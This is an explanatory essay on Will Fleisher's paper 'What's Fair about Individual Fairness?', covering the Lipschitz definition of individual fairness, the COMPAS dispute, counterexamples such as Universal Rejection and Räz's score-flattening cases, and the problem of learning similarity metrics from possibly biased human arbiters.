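# Will Fleisher's "What's Fair about Individual Fairness?"

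## What is individual fairness, and what does Fleisher say against it?

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* is a paper by the philosopher Will Fleisher about how to judge whether an algorithm treats people fairly. It appeared in July 2021 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Its subject is individual fairness, a mathematical rule that the computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They wanted to make precise the old idea that a decision-maker should treat similar individuals similarly. Fleisher calls this idea similar treatment.

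Individual fairness is proposed as a standard for algorithms that sort or score people. A college may use one to pick applicants, a bank to approve loans, and a court to estimate who will commit another crime. Many of these algorithms learn from records of past decisions and outcomes, so they can reproduce any prejudice in those records. Researchers would like to prevent this by defining fairness exactly, in a formula. A programmer could then impose the definition as a constraint and make the algorithm as accurate as the constraint allows.

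Fleisher concludes that individual fairness does not define fairness, and that nobody should prefer it to other ways of checking an algorithm or use it without them. Fleisher gives four objections: that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair, that the human judges who help to measure similarity may pass on their own biases, that nobody can say who is similar without first deciding what is fair, and that some moral values cannot be measured on a single scale. Fleisher still wants researchers to keep the method as one tool among several.

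### Group fairness and the COMPAS dispute

The main alternative is group fairness, a family of criteria that compare statistics between social groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns 2020) dates the earliest work of this kind to the mid-2000s. That work relied on statistical parity, the requirement that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. Under this requirement, a college that admits 30% of its white applicants must also admit 30% of its Black applicants. Later criteria instead compare the algorithm's mistakes across groups.

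The subject became famous through a dispute over the mistakes of COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants a risk score. Officials in many US states use the score when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news site ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This complaint concerns the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not go on to reoffend whom the tool had classed as high risk. One criterion of group fairness requires this rate to be equal across groups.

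Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered with a different statistic. Among the defendants whom the tool classed as high risk, roughly the same share of Black and of white defendants did reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed why they go together. Four quantities are tied by an equation:

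FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group who reoffend (its base rate), PPV is the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed. In the Broward County data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If, to take invented figures, PPV were 60% and FNR were 35% in both groups, the equation would give an FPR of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. While the base rates differ, no adjustment to the tool can equalise FPR, PPV and FNR across the groups unless its predictions are perfect.

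In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a closely related theorem about three other group criteria. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. So anyone who relies on group fairness normally has to choose among its criteria and justify the choice on non-mathematical grounds.

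### The definition

Individual fairness is older than the COMPAS dispute. What troubled Dwork and colleagues was statistical parity, which they thought a decision-maker could satisfy while treating particular people outrageously. Their own definition compares people in pairs, and it has five ingredients:

- V is the set of individuals, for instance everyone who applies to a college.
- A is the set of outcomes, for instance admission and rejection.
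- M is the classifier. It is randomised: for each person x it gives a probability for every outcome, written Mx, such as a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of rejection.
- d(x, y) is the similarity metric, a number for how different x and y are with respect to the task. Despite the name, a larger number means that the two are less alike.
- D(Mx, My) is a number for how differently the classifier treats x and y.

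For D, one of the measures that Dwork and colleagues propose is the total variation distance. Take the gap between the two people's chances of each outcome, add up the gaps, and halve the total:

D(Mx, My) = ½ Σ |Mx(a) − My(a)|, summed over every outcome a in A

The result lies between 0 (identical chances) and 1 (no outcome in common), so d needs a matching scale, close to 0 for people who are very similar and close to 1 for people who are very different. A classifier is individually fair if it meets the Lipschitz condition, which is that for every pair x and y in V,

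D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

In words, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves differ.

Using probabilities lets the chance of admission fall gradually as applications get weaker. A classifier that gave only a yes or no could treat two people only identically (D = 0) or as differently as possible (D = 1), so it would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart. The condition limits how differently the college can treat similar people, but it allows the college to treat very different people the same way, so a classifier that gives everyone identical chances always passes.

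Fleisher illustrates the condition with two college applicants, x and y. They have similar grades and SAT scores and come from the same high school, but y's family is less wealthy. The metric ignores family wealth, on the moral assumption that wealth should not count, so the distance between the applicants is only d(x, y) = 0.01. But the classifier learned from the college's past admissions, in which wealth did count, and it gives x a 0.9 chance of admission and y a 0.7 chance. The gap is 0.2 for admission and 0.2 for rejection, and half the sum of these gaps is D = 0.2. Since 0.2 is greater than 0.01, the classifier violates the condition. To satisfy it while giving x a 0.9 chance, the classifier would have to give y at least a 0.89 chance.

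Many classifiers can meet the Lipschitz condition, and it doesn't determine which of them a college should use. Dwork and colleagues leave that choice to the decision-maker, whom they call the vendor because their leading example is a credit card company choosing which offers to show visitors to its website. The vendor supplies a loss function L(x, a), which measures how bad it is for the vendor to give person x outcome a. The task is then to find the probabilities that minimize the average expected loss while every pair of people meets the Lipschitz condition.

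With total variation distance, this is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities, the expected loss is a weighted sum of them, and each limit on a pair can be written as linear inequalities. With two outcomes, these are that x's chance minus y's is at most d, and that y's minus x's is at most d. But the program gets long, because 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs.

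The same two applicants show how the constraint can change a vendor's decisions. Suppose the college counts a loss of 1 if it rejects x, a loss of 0.5 if it admits y, and no loss otherwise. Without the constraint, it would admit x and reject y. With the constraint, their chances of admission can differ by at most 0.01, so the college minimizes its expected loss by admitting x for certain and y with probability 0.99. If admitting y counted as a loss of 2 instead, the college would minimize its expected loss by rejecting y for certain and admitting x with probability 0.01.

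### The case for individual fairness

One argument for the rule is that it seems right. There is no good reason to treat x and y so differently, and the rule explains why. Binns traces the thought to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, on which like cases deserve like treatment. The rule's defenders add that group criteria protect the wrong thing. Fleisher quotes *The Ethical Algorithm*, a 2019 book by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, which objects that such criteria offer protections for groups "but not for specific individuals in those groups". getAbstract interviewed them both in *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*. Kearns said there that if a bank wrongly refuses a Black applicant a loan, being told that it wrongly refuses white applicants at the same rate "is cold comfort".

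The other argument is that individual fairness rules out many kinds of discrimination, including some that statistical parity permits. Dwork and colleagues list several practices that their rule forbids, including redlining (refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or not white). One that statistical parity permits is what they call the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to build up a bad record for the group. A firm can also do this damage without malice, by choosing minority candidates at random. Fleisher adapts the case to a college that vets its majority applicants carefully but uses a lottery to fill a proportionate number of places with minority applicants.

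Suppose the college admits the best 30% of majority applicants and a random 30% of minority applicants. Statistical parity holds exactly, but the Lipschitz condition fails badly. A brilliant minority applicant has a 0.3 chance of admission, while an equally brilliant majority applicant is certain to get in, so D = 0.7 for a pair whose distance d ought to be near zero.

This argument seems stronger to me than the appeal to intuition, because it identifies a definite wrong that one criterion detects and another misses. A weakness is that the lottery treats everyone in the minority group identically, so the condition fails only for pairs of people from different groups. The verdict therefore depends on the distances between members of different groups, which Dwork and colleagues expect to need human insight as well as machine learning to determine.

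### How much did its proponents claim?

Fleisher attributes to proponents the strong view that individual fairness captures the intuitive notion of fairness, supplies its formal definition, and therefore deserves "pride of place" among methods. This description fits some proponents better than others.

It fits Dwork and colleagues best. They write that "we capture fairness by the principle" of similar treatment, promise vendors an "absolute guarantee of fairness", and call statistical parity insufficient by itself. Yet they later describe a case that their rule does not handle. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and the metric sorts everyone roughly by credit score. Nine in ten of the minority land in the low-scoring group, along with one in ten of everybody else. A lender hostile to the minority can show the whole low-scoring group an insulting advertisement. This treats similar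 people alike, but it drives off most of the minority while keeping most other customers. They concede that in such cases the Lipschitz condition "may fail to prevent some of the unfair practices".

For groups that lie far apart, they offer a second method that imposes statistical parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. They therefore probably didn't think individual fairness was the only test worth running. Fleisher acknowledges the combined method and says they see it as secondary and less desirable, which is a fair reading.

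Fleisher also quotes Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), who call similar treatment "our guiding informal understanding of fairness" in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They define a procedure as fair if any two people who are truly close, with respect to the task, receive outcomes that are close. Fleisher reports this much correctly, but their purpose was to show that rival approaches rest on incompatible assumptions about the world. They prove that fairness in their sense requires the assumption that the available data reflect what people are really like. Methods for preventing discrimination between groups instead require the assumption that the groups have similar underlying abilities. Friedler and colleagues set these views out so that others could choose between them knowingly, and they did not rank individual fairness first.

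Kearns and Roth fit the description least. In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, their July 2020 summary of the book, they report "no broad agreement on what the right definitions are" and say that individual definitions give people stronger guarantees but face various barriers in practice. In the getAbstract interview, Roth said he expected that there would always be several competing definitions, however mature the field became. They also helped develop a different version of individual fairness, in which people with more merit must never do worse than people with less, and Fleisher sets that version aside.

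Fleisher's first conclusion has real opponents, because at least two groups of authors had published the view that fairness means treating similar people similarly. It is harder to find anyone who recommended using individual fairness alone. Writing a year before Fleisher, Binns described a technical literature in which many papers considered both individual and group measures important and looked for ways to trade them off.

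## Can a system treat similar people similarly and still be unfair?

Fleisher's first objection is that a system can pass the test of individual fairness and still treat people unfairly. One clear case of this would be enough to refute the definition of fairness as similar treatment, and Fleisher offers two.

In Universal Rejection, a system advises a college on admissions and recommends rejecting every applicant. Everyone has the same chances, so D(Mx, My) = 0 for every pair. No distance is smaller than 0, so the system meets the Lipschitz condition whatever similarity metric the college uses. Yet Fleisher says that applicants who could have succeeded at the college can rightly complain that they were treated unfairly.

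In High Risk, which is modelled on COMPAS, a tool estimates each defendant's risk of reoffending and gives similar defendants similar scores. Its makers then raise every score by the same large amount, without justification. Suppose two defendants a distance of 0.05 apart had scores of 0.20 and 0.25 (the figures are invented). After a rise of 0.30, they have 0.50 and 0.55. The gap is still 0.05, so the condition still holds, but both defendants now look far more dangerous. Capping scores at 1 never widens a gap, so the condition also holds for defendants whose scores would otherwise exceed 1.

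Fleisher shows how to produce more such cases by taking an arbitrary change that makes each person worse off and applying it equally to everyone. This works because the Lipschitz condition limits the differences between people's treatment but not how badly the system treats them all. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness. Philosophers had long said much the same about justice and the principle of treating like cases alike, but Fleisher knew of nobody who had used these cases against individual fairness.

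### Can the loss function rule these cases out?

Dwork and colleagues already knew that treating everyone identically always satisfies individual fairness. They found this convenient because it guarantees that at least one classifier is available when minimizing the loss.

A classifier that answers only yes or no may have to give everyone the same answer in order to treat similar people similarly. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025), the computer scientists Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the range of possible applicants has no gaps. If the classifier accepts some applicants and rejects others, one can get from an accepted applicant to a rejected one in tiny steps, and at some step the answer must change between two almost identical people. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

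A defender might point out that a sensible college usually has reason to avoid Universal Rejection, because a college that wants good students loses by turning them away. But Dwork and colleagues allow any loss function, and they let the vendor, the owner of the data or both together set it. If a college that wants to wind down a course counts a loss of 1 for each admission and 0 for each rejection, it minimizes its loss by rejecting everyone. Similarly, a court that counts only the reoffenders it releases, and never the harmless people it detains, minimizes its loss by rating every defendant high-risk.

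In these examples, the safety of applicants and defendants depends on the decision-maker having good motives. This is awkward for Dwork and colleagues, who designed their framework so that nobody would have to trust the vendor.

### Is fairness only comparative?

The main reply to Fleisher, which two referees suggested, is that both systems wrong people but don't treat them unfairly. On this view fairness is comparative, meaning that it concerns only how one person is treated relative to others. A college that rejects everybody may be acting foolishly or unjustly, but it doesn't favour anyone.

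The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew the underlying distinction in 1974. Justice gives people their due, and sometimes we can work out what a person is due without considering anyone else, but at other times we have to compare people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Feinberg and adds that some people may reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints and use "justice" for the others. Feinberg called both kinds justice, so his distinction doesn't by itself settle which complaints are about fairness.

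John Broome's essay "Fairness" (1990) further supports the reply. Broome held that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. On this view, if nobody receives any of the good, no claim is satisfied more than any other, so the result is fair even if it is bad.

Ben-David and colleagues build the comparative view into their mathematics by postulating that every notion of fairness must rest on comparisons, so a system that judges only one person counts as fair whatever it decides. In their example, one university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar university. The first university may only have made a mistake. The applicant has a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades and test scores. Under the Lipschitz condition, the proof of unfairness is always a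 pair of people like this. Universal Rejection has no such pair because it rejects every applicant.

Fleisher gives four answers to the comparative reply. One is that "injustice" is the obvious alternative name for what goes wrong in the two cases, but on the philosopher John Rawls's influential view, justice just is fairness. This answer is weaker than it looks, because Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, denied that the two concepts are the same and claimed only that fairness is the fundamental idea in the concept of justice. Fleisher cites a 2001 restatement, but a theory that puts fairness at the core of justice can still leave room for other kinds of injustice.

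Another answer draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Fleisher says that on many accounts, fair treatment is treatment that can be justified to a person, or that nobody could reasonably reject. The college's applicants could reasonably reject its policy. But Scanlon offered this test as an account of moral wrongness in general. If every act that failed it were unfair, nearly all wrongs between people would count as unfair, and a defender of comparative fairness has no reason to accept that.

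Fleisher also appeals to the intuition that if a rejected applicant called the decision unfair, the complaint would seem apt and we wouldn't want to correct it. That seems right, but the applicant may be tacitly comparing themselves with last year's applicants, or with people who applied elsewhere. Defendants in High Risk can compare themselves with defendants the tool scored before the change. The Lipschitz condition misses these comparisons because it covers only the people in V, under a single classifier. So the intuition could be right even if fairness is comparative.

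Fleisher's last answer is the best one, because it doesn't depend on what "fairness" means. If fairness is only comparative, individual fairness permits decisions that are clearly wrong, and it matters less to anyone trying to make machine learning ethical. Ben-David and colleagues accept much of this. They say they use "fairness" in a narrow sense, and they warn that passing an algorithmic test doesn't necessarily imply fairness in a broader sense.

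These two cases therefore allow a defender to keep individual fairness as a definition of comparative fairness, but a system can meet that definition and still treat people unacceptably. Universal Rejection also satisfies statistical parity, since the college admits 0% of every group.

### Cases that hurt one group more

The comparative reply helps only where a system treats everyone equally badly. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) looks for cases where the reply doesn't help. Räz notes that Fleisher never discusses whether the two original cases are discrimination. On Räz's working definition, discrimination means putting people from a socially salient group at a relative disadvantage because they belong to it, which neither Universal Rejection nor a uniform change in scores has to do.

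A system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair if it changes everyone's score by the same amount while a cutoff stays fixed. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, and many members of one group score just above that. Lowering every score by 0.1 keeps the differences between scores the same but puts those people below the cutoff. Räz concedes that an employer who lowered the scores might well lower the cutoff too.

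Räz's main cases change only part of the scale and need no cutoff. In one, a firm scores job applicants from 0 to 1 in a way that satisfies individual fairness. It then gives everyone in the band from 0.4 to 0.5 a score of 0.4, and lowers all higher scores by 0.1 so that no gap opens above the band. In another, the firm reverses the order of the scores within the band and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. The table shows both changes for five applicants.

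| Original score | After flattening | After reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The gap between any two applicants doesn't grow in either column, so both sets of new scores still satisfy the Lipschitz condition. But flattening hurts a group with many members in the band. Its stronger members lose their advantage over its weaker ones, and the group's average may fall more than other groups' averages do.

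Suppose, for example, that 50% of group A and 20% of group B have scores spread evenly across the band, and that 20% of each group score above it. People in the band lose 0.05 on average, and people above it lose 0.1. Group A's average falls by 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.045, while group B's falls by 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the two averages were equal before, they now differ by 0.015. Räz proves that, in general, if group A's scores are at least as dense as group B's throughout the band, and the same share of each group scores above it, A's average falls by at least as much as B's.

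Reversal doubles this difference between the groups and puts worse applicants ahead of better ones, as with the applicants who began at 0.42 and 0.48. The Lipschitz condition permits this because it limits only how differently two people are treated, not which of them is treated better. Räz connects the result with the self-fulfilling prophecy, because a firm that hires from the top of the new ranking may take a group's weaker candidates first.

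These cases are a stronger objection to individual fairness than Fleisher's own, since they involve the kind of relative disadvantage that counts as unfair on the comparative reply. Räz thinks that flattening could arise without malice, for example when someone sorts scores into bins.

But they work only where the groups' scores are distributed differently, and they harm everyone in or above the band, whatever their group. If groups A and B had similar scores, a firm could do little to hurt A without also hurting B. A statistical parity check could also expose the damage, and Räz recommends using individual and group criteria together.

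Räz's remaining result concerns the similarity metric. Suppose the metric sets d(x, y) = 1 for any two people whose recorded features differ at all, and the records are so detailed that no two people match, perhaps because they include fingerprints or DNA. Then every pair is at distance 1, and because total variation distance never exceeds 1, every classifier passes, including one that openly discriminates by race.

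Dwork and colleagues could fairly answer that this is an absurd metric, and that they wanted metrics to be public so that people could criticise them. Räz agrees that choosing a metric is part of the method. A milder form of the problem remains for any metric that heavily weights features that set individuals apart, because the more weight those features get, the more freedom the decision-maker has.

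### What does passing the test show?

At the end of the 2021 paper, Fleisher suggests that a pass, while not proof of fairness, is "defeasible evidence" of it, meaning evidence that further information can defeat. *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher's later paper for the philosophy journal *Ergo*, develops this suggestion into a general theory, the evidence account. On this account, satisfying a fairness criterion is potential evidence that a system is fair, and violating it is potential evidence that the system is unfair, but neither is part of what fairness means.

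Fleisher compares fairness criteria to fingerprints on a murder weapon. Fingerprints are evidence of guilt even though a murderer may wear gloves or use a weapon stolen from an innocent person. Similarly, counterexamples can show that a criterion doesn't define fairness without showing that it is useless.

New information can defeat apparent evidence by showing that it was never relevant, or by outweighing it. Credit scoring can illustrate the first. If base rates differ and we expect a fair credit score to mean the same thing for every group, we should also expect unequal false positive rates, so finding them isn't evidence of unfairness. COMPAS illustrates the second. Fleisher accepts that its scores mean roughly the same for Black and white defendants, and that this is some evidence of fairness. But the unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness, because they show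 who is harmed by needless detention.

How much weight a result deserves therefore depends on context. An auditor should first ask what a fair system would produce in this setting, given the relevant moral principles and social facts, then check whether the system does. One of Fleisher's examples is a city whose system gives every house the highest priority for lead paint removal, because the work is cheap and a missed house could poison a child. Nobody has a reasonable complaint, even though the outputs are as uniform as those in Universal Rejection.

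Fleisher argues for all this with group criteria and mentions individual fairness only in a footnote, which says that the account "can straightforwardly accommodate" it. The extension is plausible but needs some care. Fleisher assumes that the strength of evidence depends on how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A natural addition is that a result is no evidence at all if it is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true. A pass is then stronger evidence when the system could easily have failed. A system that gives everyone the same outcome, like the college's or the city's, is certain to pass, so its pass is no evidence. The same is true of a classifier that a programmer has forced to meet the Lipschitz condition.

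Fleisher also warns against what the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news", which means changing the evidence without changing what it is evidence of. COMPAS's makers could equalise the false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, but this would do nothing for Black defendants. Ben-David and colleagues describe essentially the same trick for individual fairness. If a college accepts only one of 100 similar applicants, the other 99 can all complain. The college can remove every complaint by rejecting the one it accepted, which makes that applicant worse off and nobody better off. Fleisher still allows that imposing a criterion may help if biased training data caused the violation and the main harm is a new one that the algorithm itself creates.

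Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, is more pessimistic. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan thinks that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, the fairness that matters belongs to the whole decision-making system, including the institution and the officials who use the scores, so nobody can establish it by examining the algorithm alone. Narayanan calls it a category error to treat fairness as a statistical property of the algorithm.

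Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if it showed no racial disparity. It would still help courts lock people up for crimes they haven't committed, and many people think that wrongs every defendant, however the others are treated. This is the same kind of complaint as in High Risk, but about a real practice.

Narayanan's best evidence for a gap between scores and outcomes is Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky. When the state introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though the scores were no more biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

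A risk tool could satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still have this effect, because the condition applies to the scores and the disparity came from how judges used them. The evidence account can accommodate the example, since Fleisher already holds that a test's value depends on what the auditor knows about the setting. But the example shows that the evidence takes more work to gather, because an auditor in Kentucky would have had to study the judges as well as the tool.

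## Who decides which people are similar, and can bias enter there?

A college can apply the Lipschitz condition only after someone has decided how similar each pair of applicants is. Fleisher uses two imaginary universities to argue that nobody can decide this without first judging what is fair.

In Discriminatory Admissions, a university wants students who will graduate, earn good grades and find jobs. Its system learns from the past decisions of a committee that favoured white applicants, and it admits white applicants at higher rates than Black applicants with equivalent records. The system is very accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. In Affirmative Action, another university wants both successful students and a diverse student body. Its staff add points to Black applicants' SAT scores, partly because these applicants tend to have had less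 access to test preparation. Its system learns to admit more of them. Fleisher says a suitable metric here would count a white applicant who scored 1400 as similar to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

Each system can satisfy individual fairness if its university chooses the metric. For simplicity, suppose both systems use only race and SAT scores. Affirmative Action adds 150 points to every Black applicant's score, and Discriminatory Admissions subtracts 150. In both, the chance of admission rises steadily from 0 at an adjusted score of 950 to 1 at 1450. Each university defines the distance between two applicants as the gap between their adjusted scores divided by 500.

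| Pair of applicants | Chances under Affirmative Action | D and d | Chances under Discriminatory Admissions | D and d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White 1400, Black 1250 | 0.9 and 0.9 | both 0 | 0.9 and 0.3 | both 0.6 |
| White 1250, Black 1250 | 0.6 and 0.9 | both 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.3 | both 0.3 |

Each system passes under its own university's metric, because D never exceeds d, but would fail under the other's. For example, Affirmative Action's metric puts the first pair 0 apart, while Discriminatory Admissions gives them chances that differ by 0.6. The idea of similarity doesn't determine which metric to use. The facts don't either, because race does predict success in Discriminatory Admissions.

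One possible solution is to forbid any use of race. In 2020, Mikhail Yurochkin, Amanda Bower and Yuekai Sun proposed a method that trains a system to give the same result when a person's protected features change. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) combined this method with a learned metric to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Compared with an ordinary classifier, consistency across gender and race rose from 86.5% to 99.3%, while balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. But such a method rules out Affirmative Action as well as Discriminatory Admissions, since both give different chances to the two applicants with scores of 1250. Fleisher objects that this gives up the "awareness" in the 2011 paper's title, which lets a system take account of race to correct a disadvantage.

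### How much discrimination can a metric permit?

Dwork and colleagues prove a theorem that answers this exactly. It uses the earthmover distance, which measures how far apart two whole groups are. Picture group S as a pile of earth spread over the positions of its members, and group T as a hole of the same total volume. Moving earth from x to y costs the amount moved times d(x, y). The earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest way to fill the hole:

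d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the share of the earth moved from x to y, and the plan must use up all of S and fill all of T.

The theorem applies if D is the total variation distance, no two people are more than 1 apart, and d obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly). Then the largest gap in outcome rates between S and T that the Lipschitz condition permits equals d_EM(S, T), which is the smallest average distance possible when members of S are matched with members of T. The gap can't be larger because the chances of two matched people differ by at most the distance between them, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance. The harder half of the proof shows that some classifier reaches this limit.

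If all of S sits at one point and all of T at another, 0.02 away, a college's admission rates for the two groups can differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the points are 0.4 apart, the rates can differ by 40 percentage points.

Suppose the two universities have the same applicants. White applicants score between 1250 and 1450, and Black applicants' scores have the same spread but are 150 points lower. On unadjusted scores, the earthmover distance between the groups is 150/500 = 0.3. Affirmative Action's metric reduces it to 0, so the condition requires equal admission rates. Discriminatory Admissions' metric raises it to 0.6, which permits a gap of 60 percentage points.

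Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting a metric in the first of these directions. They say affirmative action may rest on the idea that the original metric misses potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped. They add that one could look for a metric close to the original that brings the groups together. Their mathematics works the same way whether or not the metric is correct.

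"Fairness Through Awareness" says that the similarity metric should ideally express the ground truth about who is similar, and otherwise the best approximation that society can agree on. It also says that the metric should be public and open to continual revision, and that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Publishing the metric helps guard against Discriminatory Admissions, because a university could hardly publish a rule that docks Black applicants 150 points. It protects people less when a computer has learned the metric and the penalty is spread across many weights.

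### Is individual fairness circular?

Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness, because the definition would be circular. A system is supposed to be fair if it treats similar people similarly, but to know who is similar we must already know which differences it is fair to consider.

A defender could try to avoid the circularity by taking "ground truth" literally, so that two applicants are similar if they are equally likely to succeed, which is a question of fact. But the definition would then count much of what Discriminatory Admissions does as fair, since racism makes its Black applicants less likely to succeed. Other researchers don't want such a metric. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, point out that a metric might be designed to favour a disadvantaged group whose admitted members are expected to do less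 well, or to count only the attributes that people can change. These are moral choices, and a metric that depends on them can't also be used to explain what fairness is.

Philosophers and lawyers have long raised what they call the problem of emptiness for the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. Fleisher traces it in modern ethics to William Frankena in 1966. He also cites Frederick Schauer's similar point in 2018 that everybody agrees judges should decide like cases alike, but most disputes are about whether two cases are alike. Fleisher adds that a principle can be true but uninformative. For example, being born on Earth has so far been necessary for getting into college, but it doesn't help predict who will get in.

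The charge does much less damage to individual fairness as a tool than as a definition. A spell checker doesn't define correct spelling and needs a dictionary that somebody else compiled, but it still finds mistakes. Similarly, once a regulator has fixed a metric, a computer can check every pair of applicants against it, which no committee could do by hand. Fleisher considers a reply of this kind, in which the metric aggregates our earlier moral judgments and we then use the Lipschitz condition to find violations. Fleisher calls it promising, but notes that it gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness and works only where a coherent metric exists.

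A referee suggested going further with reflective equilibrium, a method in which philosophers revise their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. If individual fairness survives this process, we are justified in accepting it. Fleisher answers that a principle we are justified in believing need not be a definition, since most of our justified beliefs are not definitions. That seems right, and it isn't a problem for a defender who only wants to use the principle.

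### Learning the metric from people

Few people could put a number, such as 0.17, on how different two applicants are, but many might recognise unfair treatment when they see it. Computer scientists have therefore tried to infer the similarity metric from the judgments of arbiters, the people who say who is similar to whom.

Gillen and colleagues imagine a regulator who looks at each round of decisions and identifies the pairs of people the algorithm treated too differently, without saying by how much. They prove that their algorithm can learn from this feedback and commit only a limited number of serious violations, however long it runs. For the proof, they assume that the regulator catches every violation and never reports a false one.

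Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, mostly asks arbiters whether person a is closer to b or to c. These questions put everyone in order of distance from a chosen representative r, and a few harder questions then attach numbers to the order. If x is 0.5 from r and y is 0.3 from r, the triangle inequality implies that x and y are at least 0.2 apart, so Ilvento uses 0.2 as the estimate. An estimate that is too low still guarantees individual fairness under the true metric, because it only makes the condition stricter. Overestimates are the dangerous ones. (Underestimates have a cost too, since they could forbid the adjustments in Affirmative Action.)

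Mukherjee and colleagues' method can use arbiters' answers, but in their experiments they decided for themselves who was comparable. For the income predictions, they counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and any two people on opposite sides of that line as not comparable. If discrimination keeps a qualified woman's pay below $50,000, this rule counts her as unlike an equally qualified man who earns more than that. They later removed a direction that predicts gender from the metric, which may reduce the problem, but the example shows how easily an unjust fact can get into the definition of similarity.

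In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury to rate how likely each of 200 real defendants was to reoffend, and to say whether they would grant bail. The researchers assumed that the risk ratings encoded each person's idea of fairness, and fitted metrics to those ratings. This assumption is doubtful because participants earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, which rewarded accurate prediction rather than fairness. They also saw the defendants' demographic details, and the study didn't test their ratings for racial bias.

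### Why more arbiters may not help

The jurors disagreed widely. On average they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but the most lenient juror granted it to 76.5% and the strictest to none. Fleisher objects that averaging over many people, a natural way to deal with such disagreement, works only if the errors are random.

Suppose that the true distance between two applicants is 0.1, and that arbiter i gives the answer

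0.1 + b + eᵢ

where b is a bias that all the arbiters share and eᵢ is a random error that averages out to zero. If b is 0 and the random errors typically have a size of 0.2, the average of 100 independent answers will typically be within about 0.02 of the truth. If everyone overstates the distance by 0.2, the average will be about as close to 0.3. Adding more arbiters brings it closer still to the wrong number. The Lipschitz condition would then let a college give these two applicants chances that differ by 0.3, when the true limit is 0.1. If the arbiters make this mistake about every pair from different groups, the earthmover theorem implies that whole groups can suffer from it.

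Ilvento's main results assume arbiters who are "free of explicit biases" and, if there are several, always agree. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance any arbiter gives rather than an average. This is a good precaution if some arbiters are unprejudiced, but if all of them overstate a distance, the smallest answer is also too large. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), by Bechavod, Jung and Wu, drops the requirement that the answers form a proper metric, but this doesn't solve the problem because, as Fleisher notes, their method still depends on human judgments.

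Fleisher relies on psychological research into implicit bias (prejudice that people are unaware of) to argue that people's judgments of similarity are biased in a shared direction. In 2021, Fleisher acknowledged much debate about the size and importance of the effect, but reported that recent reviews of the evidence supported it. Some critics think the subjects in these experiments are aware of their prejudices and refuse to admit them. Fleisher replies that secret prejudice would corrupt a similarity metric just as much. Fleisher's objection therefore doesn't depend on whether the prejudice is unconscious, as long as the arbiters err in the same direction and nobody screens them out.

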